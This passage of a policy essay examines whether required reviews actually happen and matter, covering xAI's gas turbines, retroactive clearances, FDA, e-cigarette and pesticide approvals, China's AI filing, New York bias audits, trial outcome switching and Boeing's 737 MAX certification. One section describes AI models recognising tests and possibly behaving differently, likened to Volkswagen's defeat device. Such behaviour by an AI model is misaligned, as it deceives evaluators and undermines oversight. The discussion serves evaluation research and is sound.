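Builders can also start before they hold the air permit that American law requires for large new sources of pollution. Elon Musk's AI company xAI began installing gas turbines at its first Memphis data centre in June 2024 and applied for a permit in January 2025. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent the project's opponents. In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines and took the view that temporary ones needed no permit. By then xAI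 had removed the others, after the civil rights group NAACP threatened to sue. A local board later dismissed the opponents' appeals as moot. For a second data centre, xAI began installing turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in August 2025 and received a permit for 41 in March 2026. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that turbines on trailers were exempt if they stayed less than a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026. On October 30 a federal judge, Debra Brown, held that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the suit go ahead but imposes no penalty. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation and for an order to stop any turbines that lack a permit.

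### Why waiting pays

Retroactive approval lowers uptake because an official who judges a finished building faces a different choice from one who judges a plan. Suppose a factory would cost $100 million to build and bring in $120 million over its life, after running costs. It would also do $40 million of environmental damage, half of it while the site is cleared. An official who sees the plan should refuse, because the factory would leave society $20 million worse off. Once the factory exists, the construction money is spent and half the damage is done. Letting it run brings in $120 million and does another $20 million of damage, so the same official, applying the same standard, should approve it.

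The company can work out in advance that it will get nothing if it asks first and make a profit of $20 million, less any fine, if it builds first. A fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter it, or $80 million if the authorities catch only one violator in four. Even a company with a harmless project gains from building first, because it can start selling while a law-abiding competitor waits for its study.

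This reasoning assumes the official cares only about the case at hand. A government that demolished a few finished factories would lose money on each one but might persuade later builders to apply in time. This is hard to do because the losses are immediate and fall on identifiable workers and customers, while the benefit is violations that never happen.

The best argument for retroactive approval is that those losses can be very large. In July 2026 the Indian court noted that cancelling existing clearances would affect public projects worth nearly 200 billion rupees (roughly $2 billion), including a 962-bed hospital in Odisha, an airport in Karnataka and plants for treating industrial waste water. The law would have allowed all of these projects if their builders had applied in time. The court concluded that demolishing and rebuilding them would do more environmental harm than leaving them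 standing. Late clearance can also place a violator under supervision and require it to repair the damage, whereas a factory that can never become legal may keep operating without any conditions.

That is a good reason to keep the hospital, but the builder need not profit from having started early. In an earlier case, the Indian court let mining companies resume work only after they had obtained clearance and paid compensation. If the payment reliably exceeds what a company gained by not waiting, the building can stay and later builders still have a reason to apply first. The hospital is also an unusually sympathetic example, and a rule designed around it would cover many ordinary factories.

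A one-time amnesty should do less harm than a permanent one if builders believe it won't be repeated. Indian builders had little reason to believe that, because the government presented the 2017 window as a one-time measure and then set up the permanent procedure four years later. The court has now closed both, but the companies that used them generally keep their clearances, and a future government may open another window.

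Ireland eventually refused to approve the Derrybrien wind farm retroactively. When it did, the turbines had already run for about 16 years, and turbines typically last 20 to 25, so closing them cost far less than it would have when they were new. Governments find it easiest to refuse late approval once a project has earned most of its money, but by then the threat of refusal does little to deter the next builder.

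## Approval before sale: medicines, e-cigarettes and pesticides

When a law forbids selling a product until a public body approves it, the company earns nothing while it waits, so it wants to hand in its studies. Officials can also refuse the product before any customer depends on it, whereas a dam may be half built by the time it is reviewed. But the law only works if unapproved products are hard to sell. New medicines in the United States are hard to sell without approval, while most of the e-cigarettes sold in American shops are unapproved. Pesticide manufacturers in the United States do wait for approval, but the agency that grants it has mostly skipped a review that it is required to do itself.

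### Why an unapproved medicine is hard to sell

Suppose a company invents a heart pill and tries to sell it without FDA approval. The law forbids it to ship the pill across state lines, but other businesses would probably stop it before an inspector did. Drug wholesalers need licences, and a 2013 supply-chain law lets them deal only with other authorised firms. A pharmacy that stocked the pill would risk its own licence. If a patient died, the doctor who prescribed it would struggle to defend that decision in court. Medicare's drug benefit generally can't pay for unapproved drugs and private insurers seldom do, so patients would have to pay the full price. If the company made the pill abroad, the FDA could turn a shipment away at the border merely because it appeared to be unapproved.

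These businesses all have their own reasons to refuse unapproved drugs, just as journal editors have their own reasons to refuse unregistered trials. The businesses can also look up approved drugs in a public list.

The FDA can also keep up with the work. It approves about 50 new drugs a year. A company pays more than $4 million for the review of a new drug application that includes clinical data, and these fees fund much of the reviewing staff. In return, the agency works to target dates and usually meets them. A company that can expect an answer in about a year has less reason to try to avoid the process.

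Some sellers have found a way to reach patients without going through insurers or ordinary pharmacies. American pharmacies may make their own versions of a drug in some circumstances, such as when the FDA lists it as being in shortage, and these compounded drugs don't need FDA approval. When semaglutide, the ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy, ran short, online clinics prescribed compounded versions and had them posted to patients, who paid the clinics directly, so no insurer had to agree. In 2025, months after the official shortage had ended, Novo Nordisk, which makes the approved version, estimated that about a million Americans were using copies. Much of this trade was lawful, so it isn't simply a case of a skipped review, but it shows how large a market can grow when sellers don't need insurers or ordinary pharmacies.

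### E-cigarettes: the legal requirement and the backlog

On paper, the rule for e-cigarettes is much like the one for medicines. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs an FDA order before it sells a tobacco product that was not on the market in February 2007. To issue one, the agency must find that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of public health", which means weighing the smokers who might switch to it against the young people who might take it up. The agency has 180 days to decide.

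The FDA did not apply the law to e-cigarettes until 2016, when they were already widely sold. It let companies keep selling them while preparing applications, and later moved the application deadline to 2022. A federal court struck down that extension in 2019 and set a new deadline of September 9, 2020, according to Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the FDA by two subsidiaries of the tobacco company Altria and several retail businesses. So for much of the market, officials had to decide whether to remove products that people were already using, much like the official who judges a factory after it is built.

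They also had an enormous number of products to judge. The table uses the counts for October 2019 to September 2024 from FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026). These counts cover all tobacco products, but nearly all the applications were for e-cigarettes.

| Stage | Products |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 26.6 million |
| Turned away at the first check, for example for a missing form | 19.6 million |
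| Turned away at the second check, for too little information | 5.2 million |
| Denied | 1.3 million |
| Authorised | 44 |

One company accounts for over 17 million of these products. It could apply for so many because an application carries no fee. At the price of a drug review, its applications would have cost more than $68 trillion. The totals therefore exaggerate how much serious work was waiting, and they make the remaining backlog hard to estimate. Subtracting the decisions the FDA has counted, including withdrawals and closures, leaves roughly half a million products undecided in September 2024, but Helix Innovations wrote of a backlog of millions two years later. The FDA considers its figures accurate only to within about 10%, a margin of 2.7 million on 26.6 million, so its data can't establish the backlog's size.

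Koplow (2026), writing as acting head of the FDA's tobacco centre in *CTP Acting Director Statement*, said that the backlog fell by about 70% in 2025 and that new applications no longer wait for the first check. Older applications did wait, and Helix Innovations describes a set for nicotine pouches that the agency rejected after 179 days because they included an outdated form, and others that had been pending for more than six years.

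### What American shops sell

The FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarettes by December 2025, all tobacco or menthol flavoured. The total reached 45 in May 2026, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults*, after the agency authorised the first fruit flavours. The mango and blueberry pods work only when the user has shown government identification and paired the device with a phone.

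In *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) matched the FDA's list of authorised products against checkout data from convenience stores, supermarkets, petrol stations and similar shops. Unauthorised products accounted for 69.4% of e-cigarette spending in the four weeks to December 28. Only 146 of the 4,567 barcodes belonged to authorised products, so about 97% were unauthorised.

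The authorised share of sales varied widely by flavour. It was 93.1% for tobacco, 26.1% for menthol and zero for fruit, sweet and other flavours, which the FDA had not authorised at the time. Almost all disposable e-cigarettes, 97.6% by value, were unauthorised. The data leave out vape shops and online sellers, which probably sell a higher proportion of unauthorised products, so the true national share of unauthorised sales is likely to be above 69%. Schoute and colleagues may also have counted some authorised products as unauthorised, because a company may change a product's label without telling the public, but this error is smaller.

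Shopkeepers have the same trouble. NACS, the convenience stores' trade association, complains in its *Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products* that the agency doesn't identify the products it has denied, which leaves shops unsure what to remove. This is only partly convincing, because a shop could stock only the few dozen products on the public list of authorised ones. But it would then lose sales of fruit-flavoured disposables, which its customers can buy at other shops nearby. By contrast, a pharmacist who refuses to stock an unapproved pill loses hardly any business.

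### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the FDA and the customs service stopped more than 6 million e-cigarettes, worth over $120 million, from entering the country, according to CSP Daily News' *Federal Agencies Seize $86.5M Worth of Illegal E-Cigarettes*. Legal action against sellers has been much rarer. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) counts 88 civil and criminal actions by the Department of Justice in the four fiscal years to September 2025, while more than 6,000 e-cigarette products were on sale. In 50 of the 88, the department only added a business to a list of online sellers that had broken the rules. In February 2025 the Attorney General told the department's alcohol, tobacco and firearms bureau to move staff from tobacco enforcement to other work.

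Pressure on a single brand can reduce its sales. Shin (2026) studied Esco Bars, a disposable brand popular with schoolchildren, after the FDA had issued an import alert and sent warning letters to its manufacturer, distributors and retailers. Sales ended up 68.5% below their estimated level without those actions. But thousands of other unauthorised products were on sale, so many of those customers may have switched to another one.

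In May 2026 the FDA changed its approach. *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) confirms that every unauthorised product is illegal, but says the agency generally won't prioritise enforcement against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications have passed the first two checks. For flavours other than tobacco, the application must also contain the data needed to judge the product. Products that look like toys or show cartoon characters are excluded. The agency says it lacks the resources to pursue every unauthorised product and promises to publish a list of those it is not prioritising.

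Two days earlier, the FDA was still warning on its website that a pending application "does not create a legal safe harbor", as Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026) points out. Senior officials in the agency's tobacco centre had not expected the change, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

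The policy rewards companies that file a complete application, and the list could help shops tell those companies' products from imports that nobody submitted. But a company can now sell while it waits, so it no longer loses money when the review is slow. If it expects a refusal, it gains from every month of delay. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) and other health groups sued in July, arguing that the policy unlawfully lets potentially thousands of products onto the market without the required order.

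Altria's subsidiaries sued in September with the opposite complaint, that reviews are too slow. They blame the delays for the illegal market, saying that law-abiding companies had to wait while importers sold whatever they liked. This account obviously serves their interests, but it is probably partly true. However, faster decisions would mostly have been refusals. The FDA had turned down more than 1.2 million flavoured products, and a federal appeals court found in August 2026 that the agency's standard of evidence amounted to a ban on flavours other than tobacco, according to Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits*. Faster review would have replaced many illegal sales only if the FDA had also approved some of the flavours that people were buying.

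On September 28, FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing its 2021 rule on applications, citing the illicit market among its reasons. Enforcement meanwhile seems to have slackened. In *The FDA's evolving approach to youth-risk mitigation* (Tobacco Reporter, 2026), a consultancy counted 65 warning letters so far that year, compared with over 200 at the same point in 2025.

### Pesticides: the agency that skips its own review

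Manufacturers can't sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, and they generally comply. The Endangered Species Act also requires the EPA to determine, before registering a pesticide, whether it may affect a protected plant or animal. If so, the agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for salmon and most sea life, the National Marine Fisheries Service. If harm is likely, the service writes an opinion on whether the pesticide would threaten a species' survival and what restrictions would prevent that.

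For decades the EPA registered most pesticides without doing this. According to its April 2022 workplan, more than 50 active ingredients, found in over 1,000 products, were under court deadlines or the subject of lawsuits over the missing work. The agency expected these alone to take until after 2040, and they made up less than 5% of the decisions that would need the same work in the coming decade.

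Environmental groups have been winning these lawsuits for more than twenty years. In 2002 a federal court in Seattle held that the EPA had failed to consult on more than 50 pesticides that might harm salmon, and in 2004 the court restricted their use near salmon streams until the agency had consulted. Other victories had less effect. The EPA registered the insecticide cyantraniliprole in 2014 without assessing its effects on protected species. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that this was unlawful but left the registration in force, so farmers could keep buying the product. Five years later the EPA still hadn't done the assessment, and the court set it a deadline of September 2023.

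The manufacturer needs the registration, but nobody who wants the pesticide on sale needs the consultation. The wildlife services can't block a registration and often don't hear about it until the EPA contacts them. That leaves the courts to enforce the consultation requirement, but they act only when somebody sues and are reluctant to take a product away from farmers who already rely on it.

The work is also slow, because the United States has well over a thousand protected species and a pesticide may be used on dozens of crops in most states. To settle a lawsuit from 2011, the EPA agreed in 2023 to write protection strategies for whole classes of pesticide at once. It finished those for herbicides in August 2024 and insecticides in April 2025. The strategies include a points system, under which a farmer using a product that could wash into the habitat of a protected species must earn a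 certain number of points, for example by planting cover crops or leaving a strip of vegetation at the edge of the field. These measures bind farmers only once the EPA has written them into a product's label, which it does when it registers a new ingredient or re-examines an old one. The strategies should make each consultation quicker, but the EPA still has to begin it.

### China's filing of public AI services

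China has required approval before release for some generative AI services since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. That office examines the service and passes the case to the national office. The application includes the company's own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. An app that only connects to a model another company has already filed goes through a simpler local registration.

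A technical standard from February 2024 set out the test, and a national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer, which stops companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

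Nearly all of this concerns what the model writes. The 2024 standard also tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A model could therefore pass every threshold and still be dangerous in the ways that most worry frontier model developers.

However, the system seems to block unfiled services fairly well. The regulator had filed 302 services by the end of 2024 and just over 600 by November 2025. It publishes their names, and apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so an app store can check in a minute whether an app is legal. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect. Local offices of the regulator have also ordered small companies to stop reselling access to ChatGPT.

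Nobody outside the government can say how many services operate without filing. In the first months of a campaign begun in April 2025, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, several times the number it had filed by then. Some of these had broken other rules, for instance by offering to undress people in photographs, so the total is not a count of unfiled services. But it does suggest that small websites and mini-programs often launched before filing and waited to see whether anyone noticed, which a large company with a well-known app could not easily do. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment.

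### When approval before sale holds

New medicines have three advantages that e-cigarettes lack. They reach patients through a small number of licensed channels, the businesses in those channels have their own reasons to refuse unapproved goods, and the FDA has enough reviewers for the applications it receives. These advantages support one another. If drug reviews took six years, pharmacies and insurers would face pressure to make exceptions, as the FDA has now done for e-cigarettes. The compounded weight-loss drugs suggest that even a well-staffed agency has trouble once sellers can reach patients directly. In China, app stores check the apps that most people use, and the services that escape these checks mostly seem to be those that don't need an app store.

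The number of applications depends partly on what an application costs. A fee of a few thousand dollars per product would have stopped anyone from submitting applications for 17 million e-cigarettes, and would have raised money to review the remaining applications. It would also have favoured Altria over a shop that mixes its own liquids, so a legislature might reasonably set a lower rate for small firms.

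Demand may matter as much as any of this. The FDA eventually approves most of the new drugs that companies submit, so a patient with heart disease can usually get a good approved drug and has little reason to look for an unapproved one. Until May 2026, an adult who wanted a mango e-cigarette had no legal product to buy. Authorised products dominate the market for tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, although the same shops sell every flavour under the same weak enforcement. This may be partly because makers of cheap disposables are less interested in tobacco flavour. Even so, the difference suggests that shops will sell approved products when customers want them, and that an agency that refuses nearly everything popular needs far stronger enforcement than one that approves a reasonable share.

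## Reviews carried out without affecting the decision

A blocking step ensures that a review exists, but not that it is good. The official, editor or bank waiting for the document often checks only that it has arrived, because judging its quality takes time and expertise. Suppose a city refuses to license hiring software without an audit. A vendor can buy a thorough audit for $50,000, which might find a problem, or a superficial one for $5,000, which won't. Either one gets it the licence, so a vendor that considers only money buys the cheaper audit. The share of vendors with audits could rise from 5% to 100% without protecting any applicants. Heavier fines for a missing audit have the same weakness, because a vendor can avoid them with a superficial audit.

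A token review is hard to recognise from its text alone, but some of the circumstances around it are visible.

| Warning sign | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The organisation had already committed itself | The dates of the contract, the announcement and the first use |
| The reviewers tested what was easy to test | Whether the test resembles the way people use the product |
| No result counts as a failure | Whether anyone has ever failed, and what happened next |
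| The organisation paid for the report and could edit or withhold it | Who hired the reviewers and who decided what to publish |

None of these signs is conclusive. Drug companies pay for their own trials, yet the FDA still turns drugs down. ESB assessed the Derrybrien wind farm many years late and was still refused permission. But a review that shows all four signs probably had little chance of changing the decision.

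### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Organizations and Law*, a summary of her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that the act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, which left employers to decide what compliance meant. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures, but some gave those offices no real authority. Sociologists call it symbolic compliance when an organisation adopts the visible form of obeying a law but hardly changes its behaviour. This doesn't require bad faith. Employers copied one another, their lawyers recommended the same policies, and judges gradually began to treat the policies as evidence that an employer was fair.

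In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) measured the last of these steps using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had cited a policy or procedure in the employer's favour without asking if it worked. For each policy that a judge accepted in this way, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, almost as large a reduction as the roughly 70% for each policy that a judge had examined and found adequate.

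In a case from 2000, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Company policy was to report harassment to one's immediate supervisor, in her case the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

The study can't show that the policies caused the rulings, since a judge might decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Their data end in 1999, but deference was becoming more common and by then appeared in over 35% of opinions from the lower federal courts.

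Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't check everything an organisation does, so they often check its records and internal controls instead. Managers then put their effort into keeping good records, and the public takes a clean audit as a sign that a hospital or school does its work well. The argument is persuasive but rests largely on British examples, and the book doesn't measure how often audits fail in this way.

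### What New York's bias audits measured

New York's hiring law let researchers check a whole set of mandated reviews for these problems. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Few employers had posted one, but the search produced 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of a particular tool and job. Eleven auditing firms wrote the reports, and three of the firms wrote more than half.

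The audits included the required selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so employers were more willing to publish poor figures than the Cornell sample suggested.

Much of the information needed to interpret the ratios was missing. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the deliberately extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants in an audit belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. The share fell to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones. The researchers also couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires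 it. In 62%, they couldn't find the job in question.

The law also lets auditors measure something easier than the employer's actual decision. For tools that give scores, the audit uses the median as its cutoff, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, which means no disparity. It would report the same ratio even if the employer interviewed only the top 20 scorers and 15 of them were men, which would make women a third as likely as men to get an interview.

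An employer may rely on figures pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its audit may contain little or no data about its own applicants. Auditors may use test data where real data are too scarce, as they did in 16% of the reports. One of these audits used scores from a random number generator.

One auditing firm reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. It may have failed some whose owners kept the reports private, but a job applicant reading the published audits could not tell.

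### Trials that report a different outcome

Clinical trial registration has a much stronger blocking step, but it still doesn't bind researchers to what they registered. Before a trial starts, they are supposed to name its primary outcome, the main thing they will measure, such as deaths within a year. The purpose is to stop them from measuring many things and reporting whichever looks best. If a useless drug is tested against ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing a benefit, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%.

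*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* compared 559 trials, from a random sample of published articles in two medical databases, with their registry entries. Only four trials were unregistered, but researchers had registered 92 after the trial was over, and another 74 entries had no clear primary outcome. Of the 389 trials with clear primary outcomes registered in advance, 130 (33%) had changed at least one by publication. Most often, the article left out a registered outcome or no longer called it primary.

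Other studies found similar rates. The systematic review *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* found a median of 31%, with the middle half of its studies ranging from 17% to 45%. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a more recent comparison of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease, found major discrepancies in 27% and no significant difference between higher- and lower-ranked journals.

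Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, for instance if a measurement proves unreliable, but honest researchers would explain the change in their article. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switched outcomes in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 articles mentioned the switch. The effect on the results could be judged in 16 of them, and in six of those the switch favoured a statistically significant finding. So manipulation probably explains only some of the changes. But the journals that refuse unregistered trials evidently don't always compare the paper with the registration, or don't insist on an explanation when the two differ.

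### How Boeing reviewed the 737 MAX for its regulator

An airline can't fly a new model of passenger jet in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. Boeing's 737 MAX had that approval when it entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

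Boeing's own staff had done much of the reviewing. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who check designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years because its own staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

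The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, describes what some of these employees knew. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that doing so would mean more certification work and pilot training. Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In 2016 another employee raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Those concerns didn't reach the FAA.

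The committee concluded that some of these employees broke no FAA rule by staying silent, because the rules didn't require them to speak up. The employees also had reason to be cautious. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA's parent department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. By the usual measure of uptake, this review was therefore complete and on time. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the inspector general concluded that the delegation arrangement didn't give the delegated staff enough independence.

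The FAA could have withheld approval, and Boeing had to satisfy it on thousands of details, so the certification as a whole was more than a token review. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that an outside panel argued against dismantling delegation and credited the certification system with helping to make American aviation the safest in the world. The review of MCAS itself came much closer to a token one, because the people who could refuse approval lacked the facts that might have led them to do so.

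### When an AI model recognises a test

An evaluation of an AI model can avoid all four warning signs and still mislead. The evaluators may be independent, start early and have the power to delay a release, but they judge the model's tendencies from its behavior during testing. If the model detects the test and behaves differently in response, they learn little about what it will do in ordinary use.

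Volkswagen engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and turn up the pollution controls, so the cars passed and then polluted far more on the road. An AI model might acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it, if its training rewards good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests.

AI models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and developers have reported such signs in their own models. For example, a model may remark in its written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, since it might refuse a dangerous request whether or not it is being tested. But evaluators can't assume that its behaviour is unchanged, and reading its reasoning may not settle the question, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Rules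 about who pays the evaluators wouldn't help with this problem.

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. The model may decline a task, or fail at it, only because it recognised the test, but if it helps to plan an attack, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

More ordinary flaws can also make a completed evaluation less informative. Ho, Martin and Tagal point out in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that the test questions may have been in a model's training data, and that a fixed set of questions can't show how the model will respond to real users. Customers can't always test a system themselves. One prominent law school nearly bought an AI system under a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of it, and got the restriction removed only in last-minute negotiations.

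### Whether weak reviews are worth having

Even a weak review may be useful later, because it leaves a record, gives specialists practice and can be made stricter. Of these benefits, the record has the best evidence. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the gaps in New York's audits only because employers had to publish the audits, and they have since released the combined results for others to analyse. Nobody could have counted the changed trial outcomes without a registry that recorded the original ones.

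The case for specialists is less certain. New York's law gave at least 11 firms work as auditors, but they depend for business on the companies they audit. At Boeing, a specialist identified the danger two years before the first crash, but the warning made no difference because it stayed inside the company. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing.

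Courts and legislatures sometimes tighten weak reviews, as the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling did for environmental statements in 1971. In 2020, after the MAX crashes, Congress allowed larger penalties for putting undue pressure on delegated staff and ordered an expert panel to review delegation. The panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

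But accepting recommendations is easier than changing an agency. A month later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that those processes were not effective. That audit covered aircraft production, not design certification, so it doesn't show that the 2020 reforms failed. An earlier attempt to tighten oversight clearly did too little. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its delegated review unit would not advocate for the company. The survey that found undue pressure came ten months later.

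Research on employers suggests that tightening is most likely to work when it holds organisations accountable for results. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that diversity training and similar programmes did little for women and minorities, but that holding employers accountable for hiring and promotion goals increased their numbers in management.

A weak review can also do harm in the meantime if people trust it too much. One hiring software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Records are useful only if they survive. Some employers and auditors replaced their 2023 audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers had saved copies of most of the old audits, but had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before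 they had properly preserved it.

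## Which features predict that a review is performed

A party that thinks only about money will skip a review it owes if doing the review would cost more than skipping it. As a formula, it skips when

C + D > pF + qB

- C is the cost of the review itself.
- D is the cost of delay, meaning what the party loses by waiting for the review before it goes ahead.
- p is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction a party that skipped, and F is the size of the sanction. Their product, pF, is the expected penalty.
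- q is the probability that a blocking step stops a party that skipped, and B is what the party then loses.

### A hiring audit with and without a blocking step

Suppose a New York employer's hiring software clearly falls under Local Law 144, an audit costs $20,000, and waiting for it costs another $10,000 (both numbers are invented). The employer will skip the audit unless pF + qB exceeds $30,000.

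The fine looks big enough to make an audit worthwhile. At $500 to $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs between $182,500 and $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* gives the higher figure as the theoretical maximum. If the city caught about 5.5% of violators and fined them at the top rate for a year, an audit would cost less than the expected fine.

But before an employer pays anything, the city has to look at it, notice the violation and decide to impose the fine. The only available figure for the chance of noticing comes from the 32 companies where the city found one problem and the state's auditors found 17, which suggests a chance of about 6%. Suppose also that the city looks at one employer in a hundred each year and always imposes the top fine for a full year. Then p is 1/100 × 1/17, or about 0.06%, and the expected penalty is $322.

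In a hypothetical blocking step, job sites must refuse advertisements from employers without an audit. We assume that this stops half the employers that skipped the audit, and that each employer it stops loses $100,000 because it hires more slowly.

| Situation | Expected penalty (pF) | Expected loss at the blocking step (qB) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement as assumed above | $322 | $0 | Skip |
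| Fines ten times as high | $3,221 | $0 | Skip |
| The city notices every violation where it looks | $5,475 | $0 | Skip |
| It also looks at one employer in ten | $54,750 | $0 | Audit |
| Original enforcement plus the job-site rule | $322 | $50,000 | Audit |
| The same, but employers claim exemption and job sites accept nine claims in ten | $322 | $5,000 | Skip |

The probabilities matter more here than the size of the fine. The assumed loss at the blocking step is less than a fifth of the top fine, but it changes the employer's choice because a job site handles every advertisement anyway, while the city has to look for violators. The last row shows that the coverage decision can undo this, because a job site that believes nearly everyone who claims to be exempt will stop hardly anyone.

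The city's staff noticed 6% of the problems that the state's auditors noticed in the same files. This figure covers only employers that had posted audits, and it doesn't measure the chance that the city opens a file or fines anyone. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) describes the 17 as problems the city missed, which would make the rate one in 18, a trivial difference.

The formula also leaves out the cost of what the review might reveal. If posting a poor result added a 5% chance of losing a $1 million discrimination suit, the expected cost of the audit would rise by $50,000, and the job-site rule would no longer be enough to motivate the audit. The employer might then skip it or stop using the software.

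In other fields, the formula predicts more noncompliance than occurs. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, start from evidence that a surprisingly large share of firms meet pollution standards even though the expected penalties are low. They explain this with a model in which firms must report their own emissions and the regulator can force violators to comply. In this model, lower fines can increase compliance, presumably because a firm facing a small fine has less reason to lie. Habit and reputation may also explain some of the compliance.

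Regulators added a blocking step to the rules for oil tankers. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite research that put the cost of one day's detention at about $20,000, far above the typical fine. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. Part of the improvement is probably because inspectors can see a tank in port more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

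### Ten duties compared

The table applies the same questions to ten of the duties described so far. An asterisk marks a cell that rests mainly on judgement.

| Duty | Who decides coverage | Blocking step | Visibility | Sanction in practice | Reviewer capacity | Measured uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
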